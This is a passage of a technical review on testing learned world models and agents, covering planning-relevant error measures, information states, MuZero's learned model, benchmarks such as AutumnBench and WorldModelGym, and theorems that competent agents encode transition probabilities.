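Another failure arose because an event was rare in the training data. Wang and colleagues trained a separate network on 12,000 steps of purely random moves, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying", and the door opens only if that value is above 0.5. Every plan that went through the door therefore appeared to fail, so the agent wandered on the near side of the wall until time ran out and never reached the goal.

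The average errors do not show this. The network's error on "carrying" is 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network that had seen skilled play. The network's DRPE, calculated by averaging its published errors over the six relevant features, is about 0.015, lower than the 0.018 of a noise model that succeeds 97% of the time. Like the last step of the corridor, the pickup is too rare to affect an average much, so a tester has to measure the error at the pickup separately.

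DRPE may also work less well in other settings, because the planner in this experiment was designed to ignore irrelevant features and scored imagined states with a table of their exact values. A planner that learns to score states from images might respond to a distractor. Wang and colleagues regard this as a defect of the planner and suggest that every feature the planner uses should count as relevant. The measure would then depend on the planner as well as the task.

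The tester also needs to know which features are relevant. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from data by learning a value function and checking how much it changed when they altered each feature. The estimates put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant features, and the resulting DRPE predicted success no better than total error. Wrongly counting just one irrelevant feature, the fixed colour, as relevant weakened the correlation for the noise models from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant features did no harm, but only because the noise affected all six together.

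### What a summary of the history must predict

In the gridworld, the planner always starts from the true state. In a partially observed environment, the planner has only the history, which the agent has to compress into a summary. Grimm and colleagues assume a well-defined state and leave this problem for later work. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, work out what the summary must preserve.

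They call a summary z of the history h an information state if, for every history and every action a,

E[reward | h, a] = E[reward | z, a],

Pr(next z | h, a) = Pr(next z | z, a).

The summary must therefore be enough to predict the next reward and its own next value. Subramanian and colleagues prove that a planner using such a summary, called an information state, can do as well as one using the whole history.

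The belief state is an information state, but a smaller summary is sometimes enough. One example is a machine whose wear is hidden until someone inspects it. The machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then form an information state, and an agent can track both without knowing how fast the machine wears out.

An information state does not have to predict the next observation. Suppose a screen in the corridor shows slides in a fixed order. A summary that leaves out the current slide cannot predict the next one, but it can still be an information state if the slides don't affect the reward. For the same reason, a robot that only vacuums the corridor can leave the lamp's colour out of its summary.

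A learned summary will satisfy the conditions only approximately. Let ε be the largest error in the expected reward and δ the largest distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next summary. If both stay the same over T steps, the planner's estimate of any action's value is wrong by at most

α = Tε + (T − 1)ρδ,

where ρ reflects how much the estimated values vary from one summary to another. The policy it chooses loses at most 2α compared with the best policy that uses the whole history. The factor of two arises because the planner may overrate its chosen policy by α and underrate the best one by α.

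In a ten-step task with a total reward of at most 1, a model might predict rewards to within 0.01 and put at most 1% of the probability in the wrong place. In the paper's units, δ is 0.02 and ρ is at most 0.5, so α is 0.19 and the policy loses at most 0.38. This is a weak guarantee for such an accurate model, although the actual loss could be much smaller.

The bound gives designers a target that applies to histories and doesn't require a list of relevant features, because the reward determines what the summary has to keep. It is harder to use as a test, because both errors are maxima over every history and action, and a log provides only averages over the histories it contains. A summary that fails only at a rare key pickup could have very low average errors but a large δ.

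### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari video games, has a model designed only for planning. The equations in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) show that the model turns the observations so far into an internal state and updates that state for each imagined action. From these states it predicts rewards, values and the moves MuZero's search is likely to choose, but never observations. Grimm and colleagues interpret its training as a form of value equivalence.

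In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's learned model is value equivalent in practice. They trained 30 agents on cart-pole, 30 on the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were fully observed and had no randomness. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

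The predictions for the agent's own policy were almost exact over short sequences and became worse over longer ones, even within the 5 or 10 steps it was trained on. The error was also larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In cart-pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search cannot find a better policy if the model undervalues it.

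To see how much the model contributes to planning, He and colleagues removed the learned value estimates from the search. They also compared search guided by the agent's learned preferences with free (unguided) search. Free search worked to some extent in cart-pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Guided search improved on the learned preferences in cart-pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than the same search did with the true rules. It brought no improvement in Breakout.

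He and colleagues conclude that the preferences save time and also keep the search among actions that the model predicts well. In cart-pole, the guided search had smaller prediction errors than the free one. But the failure of free search probably overstates the model's faults, because the search in Lunar Lander looked up to 128 steps ahead with a model trained to predict only 10. In normal use, MuZero's value estimates would replace most of those steps. The experiment supports the claim that MuZero can plan well with a model that is accurate mainly for the actions MuZero usually takes.

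### Searching for the model's mistakes

A planner that considers more plans is more likely to find one that the model overrates. Suppose one plan is worth 1 and the model values it correctly. All the others are worth 0, but the model's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. With ten other plans, the planner chooses correctly about four times in five. With 1,000 others, it almost always chooses a worthless plan, because at least one is estimated to be worth more than 1. The model's average error is nearly the same in both cases.

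*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines this problem. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the true environment ranks them the other way round. The model of the driving logs was exploitable because it ranked never braking early above a better policy. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large.

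The definition counts any reversal, even one between two policies of nearly equal value, so this result doesn't imply that a planner loses much. The paper therefore also defines a relaxed version of exploitation and derives a planning horizon within which a planner can avoid it.

### Regret on a menu of five plans

*WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, tests models on small fixed sets of plans. For each question, Reka stops an environment at some moment and runs five sequences of actions from there, four that look similar and one random. The model receives the current frame and the eight before it, then predicts the total reward of each sequence. The benchmark selects the sequence with the highest prediction. Every sequence is run from the same state, so the choices of an earlier policy cannot confound the true outcomes.

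The score is the normalised regret,

(best reward − reward of the selected sequence) / (best reward − reward of the random sequence).

In one question, a robot arm has to press a button. The best sequence earns 620, three similar ones earn 272, 265 and 211, and a random one earns 33. Choosing the best sequence gives a regret of 0. Choosing the one worth 272 gives (620 − 272) / (620 − 33), or 0.59, and choosing the random one gives 1.

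Reka describes a score of 1 as no better than random, meaning the random sequence rather than a random choice from the menu. Picking one of the five sequences blindly would give an average regret of 0.58 on this question, slightly better than always picking the second-best, so a regret of 0.5 is weak evidence that a model understands the task. Because a blind choice is right one time in five, Reka also reports the error in the predicted rewards to help identify models that chose well by luck.

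In an earlier version of the benchmark, Reka instead took a policy that had already learned to act in the real environment and showed it only the model's predicted frames, while its actions still took effect in the real environment. If the policy earned 200 with real frames and 150 with predicted ones, the model's score was 0.75. Reka argued that success at planning depends on both the model's accuracy and the planner's tendency to exploit the model's errors. An agent trained inside a model can also learn to avoid situations the model gets wrong, so it may do well even when the model is unreliable.

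Offering only five sequences limits the planner's influence, but it also gives a model's errors few chances to affect the choice. A model could rank all five correctly and still overrate a plan that a wider search would find. The chosen sequence also runs to the end without new observations, so the test does not show how a model would perform in closed loop. Reka favours environments in which a short, fixed window of frames shows everything relevant, so low regret is no evidence that a model would retain information about a lamp seen thirty steps earlier.

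## Agents tested in grid worlds and text worlds they can only partly see

*WorldModelGym* supplies both the frames and the plans, so a model only has to evaluate them. An agent in an unfamiliar world must also decide what to try, remember what happened and work out the rules. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose WorldTest, a test of this whole process, in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies it to 43 small grid worlds. Each world has three tasks (129 in all), so an agent that has learned only what one task requires will probably fail the other two.

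### Exploring without a reward

In the first phase of WorldTest, the agent acts in a world with no goal or reward. It can return the world to its starting state at any time, and it decides when to stop. It is told what type of task will follow but not the details.

The tester then turns the world into a scored challenge,

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H),

where M is the original world and ξ is the details of the question, such as which cells to cover. M′ is the changed world, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of steps. The score depends only on what the agent does in M′, so the same test works for people and for language models, and nobody has to inspect the agent's internals. Warrier and colleagues want the questions to depend on the environment as a whole, such as whether one state can be reached from another, and not only on the events the agent happened to observe.

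The grids in AutumnBench range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. An agent can press an arrow key, click a cell, or wait for one step. It sees only the colour of each cell, so one object can hide another beneath it. Most of the worlds also have variables that never appear on the grid, such as a timer, and 17 of the 43 involve chance.

### One lamp and three tasks

An invented example shows how the tasks differ. A 5-by-5 grid has a grey switch in one corner and a dark lamp in another. Clicking the switch starts a hidden timer, and three steps later the lamp turns yellow and stays on. Until then, the grid looks the same whether or not the switch has been clicked, so the clicked and unclicked states are aliased.

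In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a recording in which someone clicks the switch and then waits three steps. A mask covers the lamp's corner in the last frames. The agent chooses among six pictures of the covered region and scores 1 for the correct one, which here shows a yellow lamp.

In change detection, the agent acts in a version of the world in which a rule changes partway through. Suppose the lamp's delay drops to two steps. The first sign of this is a lamp that lights one step early, because everything before that was possible under the old rules. Warrier and colleagues define the time of the change, t\*, as the first step at which the observations so far have zero probability in the original world. An agent that names t\* or the step before it scores 1, and one that names an earlier step scores 0. A late answer t scores

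1.377 / (1 − (t/t\*)e^(−t/t\*)) − 1.178.

If the change appears at step 40, an answer of step 60 scores 0.89, step 80 scores 0.71 and step 120 scores 0.44. The score never falls below about 0.2, however late the answer is.

In the planning task, the agent sees a target picture of part of the grid, here a yellow lamp, and has to make that part match the picture without resetting the world. It scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise.

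Suppose an agent always pressed three arrow keys after clicking the switch, and concluded that the arrow keys light the lamp. A planning test alone would not reveal the mistake, because the same moves would work again. The agent would probably fail the masked-frame task, in which the person in the recording only waits.

### Human and model scores

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. They also tested five language models that reason before answering, with one attempt per problem, and later added Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The models received each grid as an array of colour names. The humans scored 90.2% overall, and the models scored as follows.

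| | Overall (%) | Masked frames (%) | Change detection (%) | Planning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6 | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9 | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4 | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7 | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than the earlier models, but in 12 of the 43 worlds no model scored above zero on any task. These results are weak evidence about models released later in 2026.

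The human score on each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure because some people recruited online make little effort. On a task scored 0 or 1, it gives full marks if about five of the 20 people succeed. If every participant had a 40% chance of solving each such problem, the human score would be about 95%. The models had no comparable allowance for bad attempts, so the gap between a typical person and a model could be much smaller than the reported gap.

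Some model scores are also close to what an agent could get without learning anything. Guessing on the 43 masked-frame tasks gives about seven correct answers, and the two Gemini models each got 11. Claude Opus 4.6 got 19, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

On the planning tasks, Warrier and colleagues ran an agent that had no memory and chose its actions at random. It reached the goal within 1,000 steps 39.9% of the time on average, more often than any of the five original models. The random agent probably took many more steps than they did, so this doesn't mean the models planned worse than chance. But it always reached the goal in nine of the worlds, so success in those worlds is little evidence of knowledge.

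In change detection, random actions triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time. An agent that acted at random for that long and then named its last frame would average at least 16%, because even a very late answer earns 0.2. The models scored between 7.7% and 22.2%, so their scores are little evidence that they understood the rules.

The ranking of the models is uncertain too. On 24 of the problems, Claude 4 Sonnet's average was 0.26 with the original prompt and 0.06 with one of the alternative prompts. Warrier and colleagues recommend that future tests use several prompts.

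### Waiting, resetting and trying again

People and models explored differently. Every human aggregate included at least one reset in each world, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. People also tended to repeat much of what they had just done. For example, someone might click the switch, wait twice and press up, then reset and repeat the sequence but press down at the end. Any difference in the result would then probably come from the last key.

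Warrier and colleagues measured this by finding the longest series of actions that occurs in the same order just before and just after a reset. In the example, three of the four actions match, for a ratio of 0.75. The average ratio was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. This fits their suggestion that people use resets as experiments, though they acknowledge they have not shown that resetting causes better scores.

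People also waited more than the models did, but the interface may explain part of that difference. The screen people saw advanced several times a second even when they pressed nothing, so they saw what happened when they did nothing, while a model had to choose to wait.

Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from one world show what an agent can miss if it never waits to see what changes without a keypress. A blue cell moved left when Claude pressed right, up or down, and right when it pressed left. Claude recorded these as the controls. In the test recording, the cell moved although nobody had pressed a key. The world involves chance and changes by itself, so the controls Claude inferred may have been coincidences. Claude noticed the contradiction but kept looking for patterns in the recording, and finally chose the picture that seemed to fit where someone had clicked.

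Exploration explains only part of the scores, however. The worlds are programs made up partly of conditional rules, and Warrier and colleagues measured coverage, the share of these rules that ran at least once while each agent explored. Average coverage was 92.5% for people, 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet and between 69% and 78% for the other four original models. Despite its high coverage, Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 25.6% overall. Within each model, coverage correlated with the score at 0.29 to 0.40, so differences in coverage accounted for at most about 16% of the variation in scores. Even this may overstate the effect of coverage, because a world whose rules are easy to trigger may also be easy to understand.

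### Training an agent to predict rooms it has not entered

The language models in AutumnBench received no training on its worlds. Developers have recently tried to improve language agents by training them to predict what they will observe after an action. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the benefit comes from learning about the world or from something else in the training.

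The agents were tested in two text worlds, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. ALFWorld has household tasks, such as heating an apple and throwing it away. The agent reads a short description of what it can observe, such as an open microwave with an egg inside. The description leaves out what is in a closed drawer or on a table the agent hasn't visited. ScienceWorld has simple science tasks, and the agent may not know what is in another room until it goes there, or a substance's melting point until it measures it.

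Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on up to 20,000 recorded steps from each world. For each step, the model received the task, the history, the current observation and the action, then wrote out reasoning and predicted the next observation. It made eight predictions per step, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The training did not reward completing household or science tasks.

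The researchers varied only the reward. In one condition, a prediction earned a reward of 1 if it was close enough in meaning to the true next observation and 0 otherwise. In another, they compared the prediction with a real observation from a different step, so a model that learned to match its targets would learn the wrong consequences. In the last, they set each reward to 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability.

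Another language model measured prediction accuracy by judging whether each of 1,200 new predictions correctly described the effect of the action. The judge ignored wording and any details that the agent could not have inferred. For example, a prediction that the agent would open a drawer could count as correct even if it got the contents wrong.

The judge did not receive the history. Suppose the agent had seen a mug in the drawer, closed the drawer and come back later. The mug would then be predictable, but the judge, with no record of the earlier visit, would probably not penalize a prediction that left it out. Prediction accuracy in this study therefore measures knowledge of what actions do much better than it measures memory of hidden objects.

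### Wrong lessons and better actions

The trained models then attempted each task 64 times, with up to 30 steps per attempt. The table gives the average success rate per attempt and the share of tasks solved at least once. In one version of ALFWorld, the prompt listed the actions available at each step. In the other version, and in ScienceWorld, the agent had to write a valid command itself.

| World | Reward in training | Prediction accuracy (%) | Single attempt (%) | Solved in 64 attempts (%) |
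|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, actions listed | No training | 45.75 | 11.48 | 56.20 |
| | True observation | 57.00 | 37.30 | 83.94 |
| | Mismatched observation | 27.25 | 34.55 | 83.21 |
| | Coin toss | 52.75 | 30.41 | 87.23 |
| ALFWorld, no list | No training | 45.75 | 0.02 | 1.09 |
| | True observation | 57.00 | 8.95 | 52.92 |
| | Mismatched observation | 27.25 | 14.52 | 70.80 |
| | Coin toss | 52.75 | 14.34 | 74.09 |
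| ScienceWorld, no list | No training | 36.67 | 0.73 | 9.50 |
| | True observation | 71.67 | 1.65 | 11.50 |
| | Mismatched observation | 10.08 | 1.14 | 14.50 |
| | Coin toss | 33.92 | 1.25 | 16.00 |

Training on true observations raised the success rate in ALFWorld with listed actions from 11.5% to 37.3%. This is not strong evidence that better prediction leads to better action, because the controls produced most of the same gain. Training on mismatched observations produced 89% of the gain, although it made the model's predictions much worse, and training on coin tosses produced 73% of the gain.

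When the agent had to write its own commands in ALFWorld, the model trained on true observations did worst of the three trained models. In ScienceWorld, it had the best success rate on a single attempt but solved the fewest tasks over 64 attempts. The single-attempt rates in ScienceWorld are all below 2%, so they are weak evidence about which training is best.

Much of the improvement in ALFWorld probably comes from issuing commands that work. With the actions listed, 63% of the untrained model's steps had no effect, because the command was malformed or impossible at that moment. After any of the three kinds of training, the figure was below 20%. The trained models were also much less likely to get stuck repeating the same actions and observations. Avoiding these failures takes some knowledge of which commands are possible, but much less knowledge than predicting everything that happens next.

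Che and colleagues also emphasise that the trained models more often considered several actions before choosing one. The evidence for this is weaker, because a human review confirmed a change of mind in only 40 of 60 steps where a language model had found one.

An agent can succeed despite a wrong prediction. In one attempt, the agent stood at an open microwave, holding an apple. It reasoned that heating the apple there would not work and considered the stove, but then tried the microwave anyway. The microwave heated the apple, and the agent went on to complete the task.

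### Shuffled rewards and fixed decisions

In another control, Che and colleagues calculated the rewards as before but shuffled them among the eight predictions for each step, so the rewards contained no information about which prediction was best. With true observations and listed actions, shuffling lowered the single-attempt success rate from 37.3% to 28.4%. With mismatched observations, it raised prediction accuracy from 27% to 50% but lowered the success rate from 34.6% to 31.7%, so higher accuracy again accompanied lower success.

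Neither shuffled rewards nor coin tosses can teach a model which prediction is better, yet the model trained on coin tosses solved 87% of the ALFWorld tasks in 64 attempts, while the model trained on shuffled true-observation rewards solved 72%. This difference is much larger than the one between true and mismatched observations. It may come from how often the rewards varied within a group, or from chance differences between training runs. The study's published error ranges account for the choice of test tasks but not for repeated training, so small differences between conditions may mean little.

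The broader result also held with another training method. In ALFWorld, the researchers trained a model to imitate a copy of itself that was given the next observation. Prediction accuracy was 59% when the copy was given the true observation and 44% when it was given a mismatched one. When actions were listed, the single-attempt success rates were 29% and 27%, respectively.

They then compared the model trained on true observations with the one trained on mismatched observations at the same 710 moments in ALFWorld. The model trained on true observations gave the true next observation a probability, relative to a wrong one, that was on average nearly 10,000 times higher than the other model did. After reasoning about what to do, however, the two models chose similar actions, so the difference in training affected their predictions much more than their actions.

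This supports the claim that most of the gain in success did not come from learning true consequences, but it does not show that such knowledge is useless. The prompt for acting did not ask the agent to predict and compare the results of its options, so the agent may have had better predictions without using them. A planner that used the predictions might benefit more. It also matters whether the prediction errors affect the choice at hand, and a list of available actions may remove the need for much of what the model learned.

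Che and colleagues also tried coin-toss training on web browsing tasks that use screenshots. The share of 201 tasks solved within 64 attempts rose from 34.8% to 39.8%. This adds to the evidence that such training can help without teaching the model anything about the world. They did not train a model on true observations for comparison, so the result does not show how much more that would have helped.

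### Robots that act on generated video

Robotics researchers have a similar problem with models that generate video, because a realistic video of a robot picking up a cup may not help a robot pick one up. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 benchmarks in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* Of these, 113 measure task success in closed loop, 43 measure prediction quality without acting on the predictions, and only four turn a prediction into actions and score the result.

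One of the four is *World-in-World*, which scores world models by closed-loop task success. Two others are *RoboWM-Bench* and *WorldArena*, which Yu and colleagues cite as evidence that rankings by video quality and by usefulness can differ.

Success in closed loop still doesn't show that the predictions helped. A robot might have done equally well with a direct policy, which chooses actions from its observations without predicting what will happen next. Jena and colleagues argue that a benchmark should run both kinds of robot on the same tasks and report the difference. They found that only 11 of the 160 benchmarks explicitly make this comparison.

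### Telling exploration, modelling and planning apart

A single failure can have several causes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle it cannot see. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's position, its model may predict a clear path and its planner may choose it. Even if the robot then sees the obstacle, a delay in braking may leave it too little time to stop. Someone with only a record of the collision could not tell which part to fix.

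We can separate these causes by replacing one part of the agent at a time. For AutumnBench, a tester could give a model a record of a successful person's exploration instead of letting it explore, and then give it the written rules of the world. If the model solved 30% of the tasks after its own exploration, 45% with the person's record and 85% with the rules, better exploration would add 15 points and knowing the rules another 40. The remaining failures would come from using the rules badly. These figures could change with the order of the replacements, because a model that can't infer rules gains little from a better record.

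Warrier and colleagues tested an agent that had the true rules, though they did not swap the exploration records. The agent could run the program for each world, simulate it 10,000 times and search for a plan, but it scored below the human aggregate on all three types of task. An agent that used the same simulator better could score higher, so this one does not in general set an upper limit on what a model that predicts the next state could achieve, although the researchers describe it that way for masked frames and change detection. In change detection, for example, it acted at random instead of looking for actions that would expose a changed rule. In planning, it searched at most ten steps ahead. The experiment is good evidence that a perfect model isn't enough without a good way to use it.

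The opposite replacement keeps the agent's way of acting but damages its knowledge, as the mismatched observations did. If success barely changes, the tasks probably required little of the lost knowledge. The random agent in AutumnBench provides another check, because if it always reaches a goal, reaching that goal doesn't show that an agent knows the world. An agent is less likely to succeed by accident across a wider set of goals, and theorems about competent agents are meant to establish how much an agent must know to achieve such a set.

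## What an agent's success implies about its model of the world

An agent can reach one goal by luck or habit, but these become poor explanations as it succeeds at a wider variety of goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent does well enough at a large family of goals, its choices determine the transition probabilities of its environment to within a stated error. They call an approximation of those probabilities a world model. A tester can extract it by asking the agent what it would do, without looking at its internals.

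### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the state at every step and can get from any state to any other through a series of actions.

Goals consist of simple conditions that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal puts several conditions in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A composite goal is a set of sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. The depth of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest sequence.

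A goal-conditioned agent is a rule that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. Its failure rate is at most δ if

Pr(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × Pr(best possible policy achieves the goal)

for every composite goal up to depth n. For example, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time when the best policy would succeed 50% of the time has a failure rate of 0.2 on that goal.

Write p for the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For an agent that never randomises, and for n greater than 1, Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate p̂ from the agent's choices with

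|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The guaranteed error shrinks as the agent masters deeper goals or fails less often.

### Reading a probability from choices

Suppose a lift takes the robot to corridor A with probability 0.3 and to corridor B otherwise, and the robot can tell the corridors apart. To extract the 0.3, a tester sets the robot a goal that requires it to commit to a low or high beep before riding the lift ten times. The robot succeeds if it beeps low and arrives in A at most k times, or if it beeps high and arrives in A more than k times.

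| k | Chance of at most k arrivals in A | Chance of more than k | Better beep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | High |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | High |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Low |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Low |

An optimal robot switches from high to low at k = 3, and dividing by the ten rides gives an estimate of 0.3. (The published algorithm subtracts a half from k first, which makes little difference over many rides.)

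A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 would switch at the same point, because the wrong beep at k = 2 or k = 3 would succeed less than two thirds as often as the right one. If the failure rate could be as high as 0.5, the robot might switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4. Ten rides make a goal of depth 21, for which the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.205. With 1,000 rides, the maximum error falls to about 0.02.

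An agent's model can still miss rare events. If the lift went to A once in 1,000 rides, a robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could act as if the lift never went there, even on goals with 1,000 rides. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent need not learn such transitions.

They also prove that no method can extract anything about the probabilities from an agent that pursues only goals it must achieve on the next step. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to succeed. If it takes the lift to A instead of the stairs, the lift might get there 30% of the time and the stairs 20%, or the lift 90% and the stairs 10%. The two might also be equally likely to get there, so the choice doesn't rule out any value for either probability.

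### Extracting a model from agents that have one

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a random world with 20 states, five actions and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. In the test goals, which were simpler than those about the lift, the agent had to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities across ten agents for each amount of experience.

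| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

More experience reduced the error throughout, but deeper goals made little difference beyond a depth of about 50. The remaining error is roughly the sampling error in the agents' own data. An agent with 10,000 steps of experience has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If the five outcomes are about equally likely, the frequencies it has seen differ from the true probabilities by about 0.03 on average.

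This makes sense because each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to choose its actions. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction can recover a model that an agent has. It does not test whether agents built without a model contain one anyway, so the theorem is the only support for that claim.

The experiment suggests that the theorem's assumption about failure rates is stronger than necessary. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption, but the extraction still worked when the average failure rate was low.

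### Agents that toss coins

The assumption that the agent never randomises is important. A robot that chose its beep by tossing a coin could have a failure rate of no more than 0.5 on every lift goal, even though its choices would contain no information about the lift.

Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that a failure rate below 0.5 is enough to exclude this. The tester finds the largest k at which the robot is at least as likely to give the high beep as the low one, and divides it by the number of attempts, m. The error is at most

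√(2p(1 − p)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

For 1,000 rides and a failure rate of 0.2, the bound is 0.022, compared with 0.016 for a robot that never randomises. The bound becomes useless as the failure rate approaches 0.5.

Cifuentes also relaxes the theorem's requirement for how general the agent must be. The goal with ten rides covers 1,024 sequences, one for each possible order of arrivals in A and B. For agents that don't randomise, goals with only two sequences are enough. For example, the robot might choose between arriving in A once and arriving in B several times in a row. Three arrivals in B have a probability of 0.343 and four have a probability of 0.240, so an optimal robot prefers A to four in a row but not to three. We can infer from these choices that p is between 0.276 and 0.318.

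Longer runs narrow the range further, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem. But long runs are so rare that nobody could check an agent's competence at such a goal by watching it try. For example, the probability of a hundred arrivals in B in a row is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

### When the robot cannot tell where it is

Now suppose the corridors look identical, so the robot never finds out where the lift has taken it. Cifuentes proves that the result for agents that randomise still holds in partially observed environments, with the same error bound. The tester recovers the hidden transition probability, here 0.3, even if every state produces the same observation.

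The proof works because the lift goals require almost no skill after the beep. They have no time limit, so a robot that moves at random will eventually complete its ten rides, whether or not it knows where it is. Each ride leads to A with probability 0.3, so random movement succeeds as often as any other strategy. Only the beep affects the robot's chance of success, and the best beep depends on p in the same way as before.

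This result requires goals that refer to the true states. Someone who can see which corridor the robot is in has to judge whether it succeeded, and the robot itself may get no sign that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, they could not distinguish A from B, and an optimal robot would not need to know p. Cifuentes acknowledges this and leaves open which transitions a tester could recover from observation-only goals. A penalty for slow success might also make the result false, because random movement would no longer be optimal.

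The theorem does not explain how a robot could become this competent. The robot could not learn p from observations that are always the same, so it would need feedback about which goals it had achieved, or someone would have to tell it p.

### Bets about observations

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers goals about observations. Each test specifies a series of actions and a condition on the observations that follow, and the agent bets on whether the condition will hold. Nayebi's regret has the same form as the failure rate, but it only has to be low on average over histories and tests. The agent may also randomise.

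Success at such bets can require memory. In the building with two corridors, a robot that forgot the lamp's colour would win half its bets on the door's side when it could have won 90%. Its average regret would be 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 0.444. Nayebi proves a general version of this result for histories that end in the same observation but require opposite, confident bets.

This supports the claim that a successful agent tracks hidden state, at least where the bets depend on it. But the bets don't show exact probabilities, because "left" is the best bet whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi also lets the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, an optimal robot that saw a blue lamp prefers the bet on "left" to nine of the ten, which gives an estimate of 0.9 for the probability of "left".

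With K lotteries, the mean squared error of the recovered forecasts is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error could be as large as 0.15.

In this case, the tester recovers the probability of each tested observation, given the history and a series of actions. The tester cannot recover the hidden transitions without further assumptions, because different hidden worlds can produce the same probabilities. This conclusion is weaker than Cifuentes's, but the goals are more realistic because an agent can see whether it has achieved them.

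The lotteries also help to explain the role of depth in the theorem of Richens and colleagues. An agent's choice between a lottery and a bet on a single step can reveal a probability, and the theorem uses repeated attempts mainly to create comparisons of this kind. The range of comparisons, more than the length of the plans, therefore forces an agent's choices to encode a model.

For fully observed worlds, Nayebi proves an average-case version of the original theorem, which partly explains why the extraction worked for agents that failed at some goals. The theorem's bound on the error cannot fall below the average regret, however deep the goals are. If the agent's choice of an action amounts to setting it from outside, the recovered probabilities are interventional predictions, which are not enough to settle counterfactual questions.

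### Agents that adapt to a changed world

An agent may achieve many goals in one world but fail when that world changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to cope with such changes. Their agent makes one decision based on partial information, and its payoff depends on the decision and the state of the world.

They describe the world with a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. The changes, called distribution shifts, are local interventions or mixtures of them. A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v) regardless of the other variables. For example, one might fix a temperature at zero, raise it by two degrees or turn every "yes" into a "no". A mixture chooses among local interventions at random with given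 probabilities.

The agent is told which shift σ has occurred but cannot retrain. For every shift in the family, it must satisfy

E[payoff of the best policy under σ] − E[payoff of the agent's policy under σ] ≤ δ.

Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all such worlds, a tester can use an optimal agent's decisions to work out the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. If δ is small but not zero, the errors in the tester's estimates of the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the tester may miss weak causal links.

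The proof relies on finding mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose a driver is deciding whether to fit snow chains, which gain 3 on an icy road and lose 1 on a dry one. They are worth fitting if the probability of ice is above 0.25. The tester asks what the driver would do under a shift that dries the road with probability q and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the driver stops fitting chains when q passes 0.5, the probability of ice after the shift must be 0.25 at that point. So 0.5 × Pr(ice) = 0.25, and the original probability of ice was 0.5.

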